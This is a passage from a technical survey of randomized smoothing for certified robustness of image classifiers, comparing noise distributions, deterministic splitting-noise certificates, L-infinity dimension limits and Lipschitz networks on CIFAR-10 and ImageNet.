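Both formulas are cases of the quantile rule that Yang and colleagues proved for independent noise with a symmetric, log-concave density (one whose logarithm never curves upward). In terms of the CDF of the noise on one value, the rule is

R = CDF⁻¹(p_A).

Their differential method gives the proof in a few lines. The noise on one value has density proportional to exp(−φ(z)), where φ is convex. As before, only attacks on a single value need checking, so we can assume the attack raises the first value.

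1. The attack raises the log-likelihood ratio of a copy in proportion to the slope of φ at the copy's first noise value. Because φ is convex, this slope never decreases with the noise value.
2. The fastest-growing region of probability p therefore consists of all copies whose first noise value is above some cutoff c. Its growth rate s(p) is the height of the density at c.
3. As the region's probability grows by a small amount dp, the cutoff moves down by dp divided by that same height. The integrand dp/s(p) is therefore the distance the cutoff moves.
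4. The cutoff starts at CDF⁻¹(p_A), where the region has probability 1 − p_A, and ends at zero, where it has probability one half. The total distance is CDF⁻¹(p_A).

For Gaussian noise, the rule gives σ·Φ⁻¹(p_A), the same as the L2 radius, because L1 and L2 budgets of the same size allow the same change to a single value.

To compare noises fairly, researchers usually fix the variance. At a standard deviation of 1, uniform noise has scale λ = 1.73 and Laplace noise has scale b = 0.71, which give the following L1 radii.

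| Vote share p_A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 0.95 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| 0.99 | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| 0.99993 | 1.73 | 3.81 | 6.28 |

The last row shows the highest share that 100,000 unanimous votes can establish at 99.9% confidence. Uniform noise gives the largest radius up to a share of about 0.93, Gaussian noise between there and about 0.95, and Laplace noise above that.

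The order reverses because the radius is the distance from the centre of the noise to its p_A-quantile. When p_A is just above one half, a higher density at the centre makes that distance shorter. At unit variance the peak density is 0.29 for uniform noise, 0.40 for Gaussian and 0.71 for Laplace, so an attack of size 0.1 can lower A's vote share by about 3, 4 or 7 points respectively. When p_A is close to 1, the quantile lies in the tail. Laplace noise concentrates more probability near zero than the others, so to have the same variance it must also produce rare, large values. Its tail quantiles are therefore far from the centre, while uniform noise has no tail.

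The choice of noise thus depends on the vote shares a trained network can reach. To certify an L1 radius of 4, a network with a vote share of 0.9 needs a standard deviation of 2.9 with uniform noise and 3.5 with Laplace noise. If the network could reach 0.99, it would need 2.4 with uniform noise and 1.4 with Laplace noise.

### What the experiments found

Yang and colleagues compared the noises on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, which has 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes. For each kind of noise, they trained networks on noisy images at a range of noise levels, with variances matched across the kinds of noise. They certified each image with 100,000 samples and a failure probability of 0.001, then reported the best certified accuracy across noise levels at each radius. The Laplace rows below use the radius of Teng and colleagues.

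| | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **ImageNet** | | | | | |
| Laplace | 48% | 40% | 26% | 19% | 14% |
| Uniform | 55% | 49% | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| Uniform, stability training | 60% | 55% | 48% | 43% | 39% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
| Laplace | 61% | 39% | 16% | 7% | 3% |
| Uniform | 70% | 59% | 43% | 27% | 18% |
| Uniform, stability training | 70% | 60% | 47% | 39% | 28% |

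Uniform noise certified more images than Laplace noise at every radius on both datasets, and it also beat Gaussian noise. The largest gap was on CIFAR-10 at radius 2.0, where uniform noise certified 43% of images and Laplace noise 16%. Other noise with cube-shaped contours, which Yang and colleagues prove to be the best shape against L1 attacks when the vote is close, only matched uniform noise. Uniform noise's advantage over Laplace noise fits the table of radii if networks seldom reach vote shares above 0.95 under heavy noise. The experiments don't show that this is the cause, because a network may also classify images more accurately under one kind of noise than another at the same variance.

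Each entry uses the best noise level for its radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. A designer who knew the attack size in advance could get the entry for that size.

Stability training, which Yang and colleagues took from Li and colleagues, adds a penalty when the network's outputs on an image and on a noisy copy of it differ. It helped most at large radii, raising ImageNet accuracy at radius 4.0 from 25% to 39%, but did not improve CIFAR-10 accuracy at radius 0.5. This pattern is plausible, since large radii need heavy noise, which makes a network's answers vary most from copy to copy. The table has no Laplace row with stability training, so the fair way to compare the noises is to use the two rows without it. Extra data brought further small gains on CIFAR-10, where networks first trained on downsampled ImageNet images reached 74% at radius 0.5 and 33% at 4.0.

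Certifying the radius of 4 in the last column with uniform noise requires λ above 4, so the noise can move a pixel value in either direction by more than four times the range from black to white. Networks can still classify such images because they can average over many pixels.

An L1 radius of 4 is modest. On an 8-bit image, it allows 1,020 steps of 1/255 in total, enough to turn four values from black to white or to move 1,020 of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet picture by one step each. Yang and colleagues found useful certificates at similar L1 radii on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although an ImageNet picture has 49 times as many values. They also proved that no noise can certify an L1 radius that grows with the number of pixels if the certificate uses only vote shares and the noise leaves distant images distinguishable.

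All these certificates depend on sampling, so each carries a small risk of error. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness* (2021) avoids that risk by using noise with few enough possible draws to evaluate them all, and it reports substantially larger certificates than earlier work. Rounding can also cause errors, because the proofs assume real-valued noise but computers use floating-point arithmetic. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) shows how to exploit this difference to obtain false certificates on CIFAR-10. Its corrected procedure for quantized images runs at essentially the same speed as the standard one and gave very similar certificates for the classifiers tested.

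### Pixels that cannot leave their range

The worst attack in all the proofs above puts the whole budget on one value. No attack can do this at a radius above 1, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and a defender can trivially detect an image with values outside that range. *Improving l1-Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing by Leveraging Box Constraints* (Voracek and Hein, 2023) derives certification formulas that exclude these attacks. The formulas leave the classifier and the noise unchanged, and the paper reports significant gains in certified L1 robustness.

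The certified radius for uniform noise can be larger if the certificate accounts for the limited range of pixel values. For λ = 5 and p_A = 0.9, the ordinary radius is 4. The certificate has to allow for an attacker who moves one value by 4, which leaves an overlap of 0.6 and lowers A's share to exactly one half. In an image with only black and white pixels, each value can move by at most 1, so the worst attack of size 4 changes four values completely. The overlap is then 0.9⁴ = 0.656, and A keeps at least 0.556 of the votes. The radius therefore rises to 4.86, where A's share can fall to one half. If every pixel were mid-grey, no value could move by more than 0.5, and the radius would be 4.98.

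The gain disappears at small radii. If λ is 1, the radius is at most 1, and an attacker can use all of it to change a single black pixel value.

Spreading the budget over more values also weakens an attack on Laplace noise. The probability of the other labels grows by the full factor e^(r/b) only on noisy copies where the noise moves every attacked value at least as far as the attack does, in the same direction. These copies have probability ½·e^(−r/b) when the attack changes one value, and each additional value halves that probability. Once it falls below 1 − p_A, the probability of the other labels can no longer grow by the full factor, and the certificate improves.

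### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

In April 2026 *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reported L1 certified accuracies far above those of Yang and colleagues. With uniform noise, it reports 86.1% on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 and 81.0% at radius 3.0, and 71.6% and 49.9% on ImageNet at the same radii. The networks were trained without noise. "Laplace" in the title refers to Laplace's method of approximating a distribution by a Gaussian, and the procedure doesn't require Laplace noise.

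Ordinary smoothing counts the labels of real noisy copies. This method estimates the count from the clean image in four steps.

1. Run the clean image through the network once. Record the score for each label and how the network's last features respond to a tiny change in each pixel.
2. Assume that the features respond to the noise in the same linear way. The noise then spreads the scores into a roughly Gaussian cloud around the clean ones. The cloud also includes some uncertainty about the weights of the last layer.
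3. Replace the Gaussian with a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random lists of label probabilities and has a closed formula for its parameters.
4. Draw 100,000 such lists, count how often A has the highest probability, compute a lower confidence bound from the count, and put it into the usual radius formula.

Because no noisy copies go through the network, certifying a CIFAR-10 image takes 0.7 seconds instead of 9.8, and certifying an ImageNet image takes 10.8 seconds instead of 123.5.

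The guarantee differs from that of ordinary smoothing, even though the paper calls it statistically sound. The confidence bound in ordinary smoothing limits the true p_A, whereas the one in step 4 limits only the share of Dirichlet draws that favour A. Drawing more lists makes the estimate of that share more precise but brings it no closer to p_A if the approximation is wrong.

The paper bounds only the approximation error in step 3. This bound assumes that the scores vary little under the noise, and it includes an unspecified constant. The paper justifies the linear assumption in step 2 for small noise but does not bound its error. With σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the noise on an image has an L2 length of about 28, while the L2 distance between an all-black image and an all-white one is only 55. A valid certificate would need a proven bound on the total error for each image, to subtract from the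 estimated share.

The certificate also cannot apply to the approximation treated as a classifier. The proofs of randomized smoothing compare one fixed set of noisy copies under two noise distributions. At the attacked image, the approximation is recomputed from new scores and slopes, so the proofs do not limit how far its estimated share can fall.

The paper's own measurements show how large the error can be. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, at σ = 0.5, the new method gives 85.4% certified accuracy at an L2 radius of zero. Ordinary sampling gives 8.4%, below the 10% expected from random guessing. On ImageNet the figures are 67.0% and 0.4%. At radius zero, both methods should measure the share of images for which the network labels most noisy copies correctly. Sampling measures this directly, so the approximation must overstate p_A for most images.

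The L1 figures have even less support. The paper's theory covers only Gaussian noise and leaves other kinds to future work. Step 2 uses only the noise's covariance, so uniform and Laplace noise of equal variance give the same estimated share, even if a real network would respond to them very differently. At an L1 radius of 3.0 on CIFAR-10, the method reports 81.0% for uniform noise, while sampling gives 9.1%.

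The L1 figures are therefore estimates from a simplified model of the network, and they don't rule out a successful attack within the stated radius. The sampled results for networks trained with noise are ordinary certificates. With uniform noise, certified accuracy is 69.8% at radius 0.5 and 29.2% at radius 3.0 on CIFAR-10, and 53.6% and 30.8% at the same radii on ImageNet. As a check on the work of Yang and colleagues, these results are all within about three points of the 2020 figures without stability training.

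## Splitting noise and exact L1 certificates

Uniform noise moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image independently, which creates too many possible noisy copies to run the base classifier on all of them. *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) replaced uniform noise with a random rounding that has the same L1 radius but needs only one random number per copy. On 8-bit images that number has at most a few thousand possible values, so a program can try them all and count the votes exactly. Earlier work had derandomized smoothing for patch attacks, where a block has few possible positions, but not for a norm-bounded attack on an arbitrary network at this scale.

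### Rounding to a random interval

Levine and Feizi call their method smoothing with splitting noise. When λ is at least 0.5, it treats each value of the image as follows.

1. Draw a threshold uniformly between 0 and 2λ.
2. If the threshold is below 1, it splits the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals. Replace the value with the centre of the interval that contains it.
3. If the threshold is 1 or more, it splits nothing. Replace the value with 0.5, the centre of the whole range.

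With a threshold of 0.4, a value of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and a value of 0.9 becomes 0.7. With a threshold of 1.7, both become 0.5. If λ is below 0.5, the thresholds repeat every 2λ and cut the range into more intervals.

The certificate compares the clean and attacked images under the same thresholds. A value that the attacker moves by |δ_i| ends up in a different interval only if a threshold falls between its old and new positions, which has probability |δ_i|/(2λ). By the union bound, the probability that any value falls in different intervals in the two images is at most r/(2λ), where r is the L1 size of the attack. Uniform noise has the same overlap bound Δ, so the radius 2λ(p_A − ½) also holds here.

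### One random number for the whole image

The proof for uniform noise multiplies the overlaps of the separate values, which requires independent noise. Because adding probabilities doesn't require independence, the thresholds can depend on each other in any way, as long as each one is uniform between 0 and 2λ on its own.

In an 8-bit image, every value is a multiple of 1/q, with q = 255. Levine and Feizi place the thresholds halfway between neighbouring levels, which leaves 2λq equally likely thresholds per value. An attacker who moves a value by |δ_i| crosses exactly q·|δ_i| of them, so the noisy values still differ with probability |δ_i|/(2λ). With independent thresholds, an image of d values would have (2λq)^d possible noisy copies. If one base threshold determines all the others, the image has only 2λq, or about 3,090 at the largest noise level in the experiments (λ = 6.06).

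The simplest way to link the thresholds is to give every value the same one, but this works badly when λ is large. At λ = 6.06, the threshold is above 1 in 92% of the draws, and every value of the copy then becomes 0.5. The base classifier gives all these blank copies the same label, whatever the image, so a label's vote share could vary by at most 8 percentage points between images.

Levine and Feizi avoid this by giving each value its own offset, fixed before training. The threshold for value i is

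s_i = (s_base + v_i) mod 2λ,

where s_base is the random base threshold and v_i is the offset. As s_base takes each of its possible values once, so does every s_i, which keeps each threshold uniform. In any single copy, though, only about 8% of the thresholds fall below 1. On CIFAR-10 that is roughly 250 values scattered over the image. For each of them the base classifier can work out the threshold and the side on which the original value lay, and the rest are 0.5.

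The offsets come from a pseudorandom generator with a stored seed, and they must be the same in training and when the classifier is used. The proof holds for any fixed offsets, so the certificate doesn't depend on keeping the seed secret. In a test with three seeds on CIFAR-10, the best certified accuracies differed by at most 0.65 points.

Counting all the votes also gives p_B exactly. Sampling methods usually set it to 1 − p_A, so they cannot certify a label with less than half the votes. With exact shares the radius is

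R = λ(p_A − p_B).

If the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up 30%, this gives a radius of 0.91 at λ = 6.06. Sampling could also use the runner-up's share, but it would need a separate statistical bound for each label. Ties go to the label that comes first in a fixed order, so the program reduces the margin slightly when the runner-up comes before the winner.

"Exact" refers to the vote shares, and the certified radius can still be smaller than the true one. Suppose λ = 2 and all values share a threshold, so that three quarters of the copies are blank. A label with 80% of the votes must have won the blank copies, so it keeps at least 75% on every image. No attack can change it, but the formula certifies a radius of only 1.2.

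The guarantee also assumes that the attacked image is 8-bit. Levine and Feizi consider this a mild condition because an attacker who saves the image in a standard file has to round it anyway. The guaranteed radius would shrink by up to half against an attacker who could submit finer values, because moving a value by just over half a step is enough to cross a threshold.

### Why uniform noise cannot share its randomness

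At λ = 0.5, splitting noise and uniform noise look almost the same. A single split value has the same distribution as the original value plus uniform noise, with the sum halved and shifted by a quarter. But adding one random number to every value, the same trick applied to uniform noise, does not work in general, as Levine and Feizi show with a two-pixel counterexample.

The base classifier returns A if the first pixel exceeds the second by more than 0.4. The clean image is (0.8, 0.2) and the attacked image is (0.6, 0.4), an L1 change of 0.4. Under the certificate for uniform noise with λ = 0.5, A can lose at most 40% of the votes. If both pixels receive the same noise, their difference is 0.6 on every noisy copy of the clean image and 0.2 on every noisy copy of the attacked one, so A's share of the votes falls from 100% to zero.

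Splitting noise with one threshold for both pixels passes the same test. A threshold of 0.5 turns both images into (0.75, 0.25), and a threshold of 0.1 turns both into (0.55, 0.55). The copies differ only when the threshold is between 0.2 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8. These ranges cover 40% of thresholds, which exactly equals the bound.

At λ = 0.5, anyone can read the thresholds off a split copy, and they are the same for every image that could have produced it. All those images therefore produce the copy with the same probability, even if the thresholds depend on one another. With additive noise, each image needs a different noise vector to produce the same copy, and dependence between the noise values can rule some of these vectors out. Levine and Feizi prove that the two methods can produce the same copies of every image only if the noise on all values is independent.

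### What the network has to ignore

Besides exact vote counting, splitting noise has a second advantage at larger λ, which is that the base classifier has to learn to ignore only one uninformative value instead of a wide range of them. Under uniform noise with λ = 1.5, all original values between 0 and 1 are equally likely to produce a given noisy value between −0.5 and 1.5, so a noisy value in that range carries no information about the pixel. Two thirds of noisy values fall there. At λ = 6.06, the uninformative range runs from −5.06 to 6.06 and contains 92% of noisy values. Splitting noise hides a pixel equally often, but always replaces it with 0.5.

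For each pixel, uniform and splitting noise carry the same information, since a simple formula converts a uniform noisy value into a split one, and a network could in principle learn that formula. Levine and Feizi tested this by placing a denoising network in front of the classifier and training it in three ways. At standard deviations of 2.0 and above, independent splitting noise still did better than uniform noise under all three. They suggest that uniform noise may be just as hard for the denoiser to learn as it is for the classifier.

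### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Levine and Feizi retrained the uniform-noise networks of Yang and colleagues with the original code and trained their own networks in the same way. The table gives the best certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set over 15 noise levels at each L1 radius.

| | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70.5% | 58.4% | 43.2% | 26.0% | 17.1% |
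| Uniform, stability training | 71.1% | 60.4% | 47.1% | 38.6% | 27.1% |
| Splitting, exact | 72.3% | 63.1% | 51.3% | 42.7% | 33.6% |
| Splitting, exact, stability training | 71.2% | 61.0% | 49.4% | 42.7% | 36.5% |

The advantage grows with the radius, from about one percentage point at 0.5 to more than nine at 4.0. Accuracy on clean images also improved. Without stability training, the network that gave the result at radius 4.0 labelled 65.4% of them correctly, against 53.4% for uniform noise at the same standard deviation of 3.5, though the uniform figure comes from a vote over only 64 noisy copies. Stability training had helped uniform noise, but it lowered the results for splitting noise at radii below 3.0, and Levine and Feizi don't explain why. On ImageNet, splitting noise gave higher certified accuracy at all three noise levels they tested.

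The exact method took 0.41 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image at the largest noise level, compared with 13.44 seconds for uniform noise with 100,000 samples. The amount of computation is proportional to λ, so small radii need even less. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the exact method needs 441 runs of the network.

To find the source of the gain, Levine and Feizi also tested splitting noise with independent thresholds. This variant keeps the easier representation but is certified by sampling instead of an exact count.

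- At a standard deviation of 0.15, the three methods hardly differed, and with stability training uniform noise was slightly ahead of the exact method.
- At medium noise, independent splitting noise did about as well as uniform noise, and the exact method beat both. The gain there comes mainly from the exact count.
- At high noise, the largest gap was between uniform noise and independent splitting noise, which points to the representation.

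The comparison does not fully separate the two causes, because the exact method also trains its network on a few thousand fixed threshold patterns, which may be easier to learn than independent ones. The exact count helped less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, especially at high noise.

### Attacks measured with p below 1

Levine and Feizi's follow-up, *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models* (2022), certifies against attacks whose size is measured by something between L0 and L1. For a p between 0 and 1, the Lp size of an attack is the sum of |δ_i|^p, where δ_i is the change to value i, raised to the power 1/p. With p = ½, changing one value by 1 gives a sum of 1, while changing four values by 0.25 gives a sum of 2, although both attacks have an L1 size of 1. Small changes count relatively heavily, as they do under L0, but still less than a complete change. Levine and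 Feizi knew of no such attacks in practice, but proposed the defence in anticipation of physical attacks that alter a few pixels completely and others slightly.

The earlier method fixes the interval width at 2λ, so the probability that a change separates two values rises linearly with the size of the change. The new method draws the width at random for each value. This makes the probability a concave function of the change, because narrow intervals add nothing further once the change exceeds their width. A suitable distribution of widths can produce any smooth concave curve from 0 to at most 1. The distribution for the curve |δ_i|^p/α, where α ≥ 1 sets the strength of the noise, is as follows.

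- With probability (1 − p)/α, draw the width from a Beta(p, 1) distribution, whose density at width w is p·w^(p−1).
- With probability p/α, use a width of 1.
- Otherwise, hide the value completely.

With α = 1 and p = ½, a change of 0.25 is then visible to the base classifier with probability 0.5. Because widths vary, the network receives both ends of each interval instead of its centre. Adding up the probabilities as before shows that an attack can change any label's vote share by at most its total cost divided by α, which gives the radius

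R = (α(p_A − p_B)/2)^(1/p).

At α = 18 and p = ½, shares of 0.7 and 0.1 give a radius of (5.4)² ≈ 29, which lets an attacker change only five values completely.

Derandomizing this scheme is harder because the widths have unequal probabilities. One random width for the whole image would allow an exact count, but most draws would hide every value at once, and the guarantee would depend only on the L1 size of the attack. Levine and Feizi instead listed 1,000 equally likely combinations of width and threshold and gave each value its own fixed starting point in the list. An integer program chose the combinations in about ten minutes or less, keeping the resulting curve within 0.02 of the target and never above it, which makes the certificate exact. For larger α they lengthened the list to 1,000α entries, at most 18,000 in the main experiments, by adding entries that hide the value.

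The method was compared with the 2021 L1 certificates, converted by norm inequalities. These are the best certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for p = ½.

| L½ radius | Values the attacker can change completely | Converted L1 certificate | Random widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 42.7% | 56.7% |
| 40 | 6 | 28.7% | 42.3% |
| 80 | 8 | 7.0% | 16.3% |

At large α the two certificates use nearly the same formula, so the gain comes from the base classifier. At α = 18 it labelled 60.8% of individual noisy copies correctly with random widths and 49.5% with the fixed width. On ImageNet the figures were 49.8% and 40.4%.

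As p approaches 0, the curve becomes a step, and each value is either shown unchanged or hidden. When α is a whole number, the exact method needs only α copies, and each value appears in exactly one of them, so an attacker who changes k values can alter at most k votes. The certificates were somewhat weaker than those of randomized ablation, which samples the visible pixels at random, but the slowest ImageNet setting took only 100 runs and 0.13 seconds per image.

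### The difficulty with L2

Levine and Feizi left exact L2 certification at ImageNet scale as an open problem, because their proof requires attack size to be measured by a sum of concave functions of the changes to each pixel value. L2 uses squared changes, which are convex, and no choice of widths avoids this problem. Suppose the probability that changing a pixel value also changes its noisy version were at most the square of the change. For a change of 0.5, this limit would be 0.25. But the same change can be made in a hundred steps of 0.005, each with a probability of at most 0.000025, so the total probability is at most 0.0025. As the steps shrink, this limit falls to zero, so the noisy value cannot depend on the pixel at all.

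*Deterministic Certification to Adversarial Attacks via Bernstein Polynomial Approximation* (Kao, Ko and Lu, 2020) uses Bernstein polynomials to certify L2 robustness. A Bernstein polynomial smooths a function by averaging its values on a regular grid with fixed weights. This requires no sampling, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the dimension. With ten points per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image would need 10^3072 points. Kao and colleagues therefore smooth only a low-dimensional layer inside the network and limit the sensitivity of the earlier layers by other means. They consider the method unlikely to scale to ImageNet.

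Restricting the base classifier also makes exact certificates possible. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (2022) uses sums of simple rules, each comparing one input value with a threshold. If the noise is independent across input values, a program can compute the exact distribution of the sum, with uniform noise for L1 and Gaussian noise for L2. At telling handwritten 2s from 6s, the ensembles reached 82.7% certified accuracy at an L1 radius of 5.0. This task is far easier than CIFAR-10, so the figure can't be compared with those for networks. Raising λ, the uniform noise level, barely reduced accuracy on clean images, while more Gaussian noise usually lowered it.

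*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) removes the randomness from any certification procedure by fixing several random strings in advance, running the procedure once with each, and reporting the median radius. The result is repeatable, but it is only statistically close to what the random procedure would give, and an unlucky choice of strings can still produce a wrong radius.

Researchers still rely on sampling to certify unrestricted networks against L2 attacks. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images using 10,000 noisy copies of each, with a permitted failure rate of 0.1%. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (October 2026) explains that sampling is needed because the smoothed classifier has no closed form.

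## L-infinity attacks: why Gaussian noise is hard to beat

An L-infinity attacker may change all d values of an image, so a Gaussian certificate with L2 radius R covers L-infinity attacks only up to R/√d. This radius is small for large images. Researchers usually test L-infinity defences on CIFAR-10 at radii of 2/255 and 8/255.

| | CIFAR-10 (d = 3,072) | ImageNet (d = 150,528) |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity radius from an L2 radius of 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 0.33/255 |
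| L2 radius needed for 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| L2 radius needed for 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 |

Even if all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the certified L2 radius is only about 3.8σ. Certifying an L-infinity radius of 8/255 on ImageNet would therefore require a σ of at least 3.2, or 9.5 if the vote share is 0.9.

Better analysis of the same Gaussian votes cannot increase the converted radius, and Zhang and colleagues proved that this also holds for a wider family of spherical noise. Getting a larger radius from the same vote share requires noise of a different shape.

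### Noise shaped for the attack

Yang and colleagues worked out which noise contours lose votes most slowly when the vote is close. Against L-infinity attacks, the best contour is a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron, a solid with twelve diamond-shaped faces, in three. In higher dimensions it is a complicated polytope that is hard to sample from. A ball is a good substitute because its rate of loss approaches the minimum as the dimension d grows, whereas the rates for the cube and the cross-polytope (the contour of Laplace noise) stay well above the minimum.

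To see how large the difference is, suppose every value of a CIFAR-10 image changes by 1/255 and the noise on each value has a standard deviation of 1.

- With uniform noise, the shifted cube keeps only 3% of its overlap with the old one, so even a unanimous vote gives no certificate.
- With Laplace noise, a label can lose about 12 percentage points of its vote share.
- With Gaussian noise, it can lose about 9.

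Under uniform noise, the clean image could not have produced a noisy copy if even one value falls outside its old interval, and with 3,072 shifted values this nearly always happens. Under smooth noise, each shifted value adds a little evidence of the attack. The Cramér-Rao bound implies that, among all noise distributions with the same variance that are applied independently to each value, Gaussian noise gives the least evidence of a small shift.

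Yang and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the geometry. At matched variances, networks trained with noise that had spherical contours certified more images against L-infinity attacks than networks trained with noise that had cubical or cross-polytope contours. Changing the profile of the spherical noise didn't help against L2 attacks, where uniform noise over a ball and noise with exponential or power-law tails did about as well as Gaussian noise.

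Zhang and colleagues tried to improve on the Gaussian by shortening the noise. In high dimensions, Gaussian noise almost always has a length close to σ√d, so hardly any noisy copies lie near the original image. They multiplied the Gaussian density by ‖z‖^(−k), where z is the noise vector, which pulls the noise toward the centre as k increases. Against L-infinity attacks they proposed two versions:

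- a density that depends only on the largest noise value, proportional to ‖z‖∞^(−k) · exp(−‖z‖∞²/(2σ²));
- a mixed density, proportional to ‖z‖∞^(−k) · exp(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²)).

Among noise vectors of equal L2 length, the mixed density gives higher probability to those spread evenly over the values, as the worst attack is. In a five-dimensional test it gave the best trade-off between vote share and robustness. The density based on the largest value alone did worse than spherical noise, and Zhang and colleagues proved that it is unsuitable for L-infinity attacks. They therefore tested only the mixed density on CIFAR-10, comparing it with the converted Gaussian certificate.

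| L-infinity radius | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 58% | 42% | 31% | 25% | 18% | 13% |
| Mixed | 60% | 47% | 38% | 32% | 23% | 17% |

The gain is real, but its cause is unclear. Zhang and colleagues reused networks trained with Gaussian noise, and raising k shortens the noise vectors without retraining, so some of the gain may come from a better-tuned noise level. The same doubt applies to their L2 results. Their spherical family beat the Gaussian by one to three points, but Yang and colleagues, who trained a network for each noise, found no spherical noise that beat it.

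Few other papers have tried to beat Gaussian noise against L-infinity attacks. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025), which varies the noise from pixel to pixel, had only two earlier L-infinity methods to compare with.

### The dimension limit

Yang and colleagues proved a limit on the radius that can be certified from vote shares alone in any Lp norm with p above 2. It covers every smoothing scheme that meets two conditions, even if the noise depends on the input. First, a label with a vote share of at least ½ + s must keep at least half the votes under any attack smaller than ε. Second, for any two images at a distance of 1 or more, some base classifier must have vote shares that differ by at least ℓ. If s/ℓ is below a certain constant, ε can be at most a constant times d^(1/p − 1/2). For L-infinity, this limit shrinks as 1/√d. Gaussian noise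 already achieves that rate, so other noise can improve only the constant.

The proof treats a smoothing scheme as a map from images to distributions of noisy copies. Robustness requires the distributions of nearby images to be close in total variation distance, and distinguishability requires those of distant images to be far apart. If each of an image's d values changes by 1, up or down at random, the combined change still has an L-infinity size of 1. In total variation distance, d equal steps with random signs add up, on average, to at least a constant multiple of √d times the length of one step. Any map from L-infinity distance to total variation distance must therefore distort distances by a factor of order √d, and the certified radius shrinks by that factor.

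In 2020, Blum and colleagues showed that, under mild conditions, any smoothing distribution for p above 2 must put large noise on the individual values. The same year, Kumar and colleagues showed that certain classes of smoothing distributions cannot certify L-infinity robustness without a loss that depends on the dimension. Yang and colleagues regard Blum and colleagues' result as indirect evidence, because it does not directly limit how useful a smoothed classifier can be. They regard their own theorem as more general than Kumar and colleagues' theorem, because it rules out every class of distributions.

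The theorem still depends on distinguishability, which Yang and colleagues call a very mild assumption, though it is more demanding for L-infinity than that suggests. Two photographs that differ in one value, black in one and white in the other, are at distance 1, so the noise must leave them distinguishable even though few classifiers need to tell them apart. If σ grew in proportion to √d, the L-infinity radius at a given vote share would stay constant. The noise would hide any one-value difference, but images that differ substantially in most of their values would remain distinguishable. The theorem does not rule out this scheme, which works only if networks can keep their vote shares high under such heavy noise.

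So far, certified L2 radii have not grown enough with image size to keep the L-infinity radius constant. In the Gaussian results that Zhang and colleagues report, 17% of CIFAR-10 images have a certificate at an L2 radius of 1.25, and 19% of ImageNet images have one at 2.0, which is 1.6 times as large. ImageNet images have 49 times as many values, so the L2 radius would have to be seven times as large to give the same L-infinity radius. The tasks and networks differ, but the gap between 1.6 and seven is wide.

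Yang and colleagues identify two ways around the limit. One is to measure more about the base classifier than its vote share, as Dvijotham and colleagues and Ettedgui and colleagues did. The other is to use the structure of problems with more than two labels, because the theorem covers only two labels and the limit may be weaker with more. But existing certificates use only the two most likely labels and bound each one separately, so the limit still applies to them. Neither approach has contributed to the L-infinity accuracies in this section.

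### Smoothing beside deterministic certificates

Deterministic methods analyse the network itself, so they are not subject to the limit on vote shares. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced SortNet, a network whose scores cannot change by more than the L-infinity size of the change in the input. If the top score leads the runner-up by 0.1, no attack smaller than 0.05 can change the prediction. One run of the network gives the certificate, without sampling.

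The certified radius can shrink with the dimension here too. Ordinary layers that limit changes in this way multiply the inputs by weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues proved that networks built from such layers cannot certify a radius above 1/(2d) on some simple datasets of black and white values. In one example, the label depends on whether any value is white. An image with no white value and an image with one are at L-infinity distance 1, so a radius of ½ is possible in principle. A weighted sum that spreads its limited weight over all d values changes little when one value turns white, while the maximum changes by the full amount. SortNet therefore sorts the inputs to each unit before weighting them. Smoothing cannot use this fix directly, because its certificate treats the base classifier as a black box.

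The table gives CIFAR-10 results, all from the comparison by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues except the mixed-noise row. They list the converted Gaussian figures as the best known for smoothing in 2022. COLT is a deterministic method that certifies with an integer-programming solver.

| | Clean, 2/255 model | Certified at 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 model | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian smoothing, converted | 78.8% | 62.6% | 52.3% | 25.2% |
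| Mixed noise (2020) | – | 60% | – | 32% |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

At 2/255, smoothing was slightly ahead, though its guarantee has a small chance of being wrong, unlike those of the other methods. At 8/255, SortNet beat even the mixed noise by eight points. It certified the whole test set in 8 seconds, while COLT needed about 100,000 seconds.

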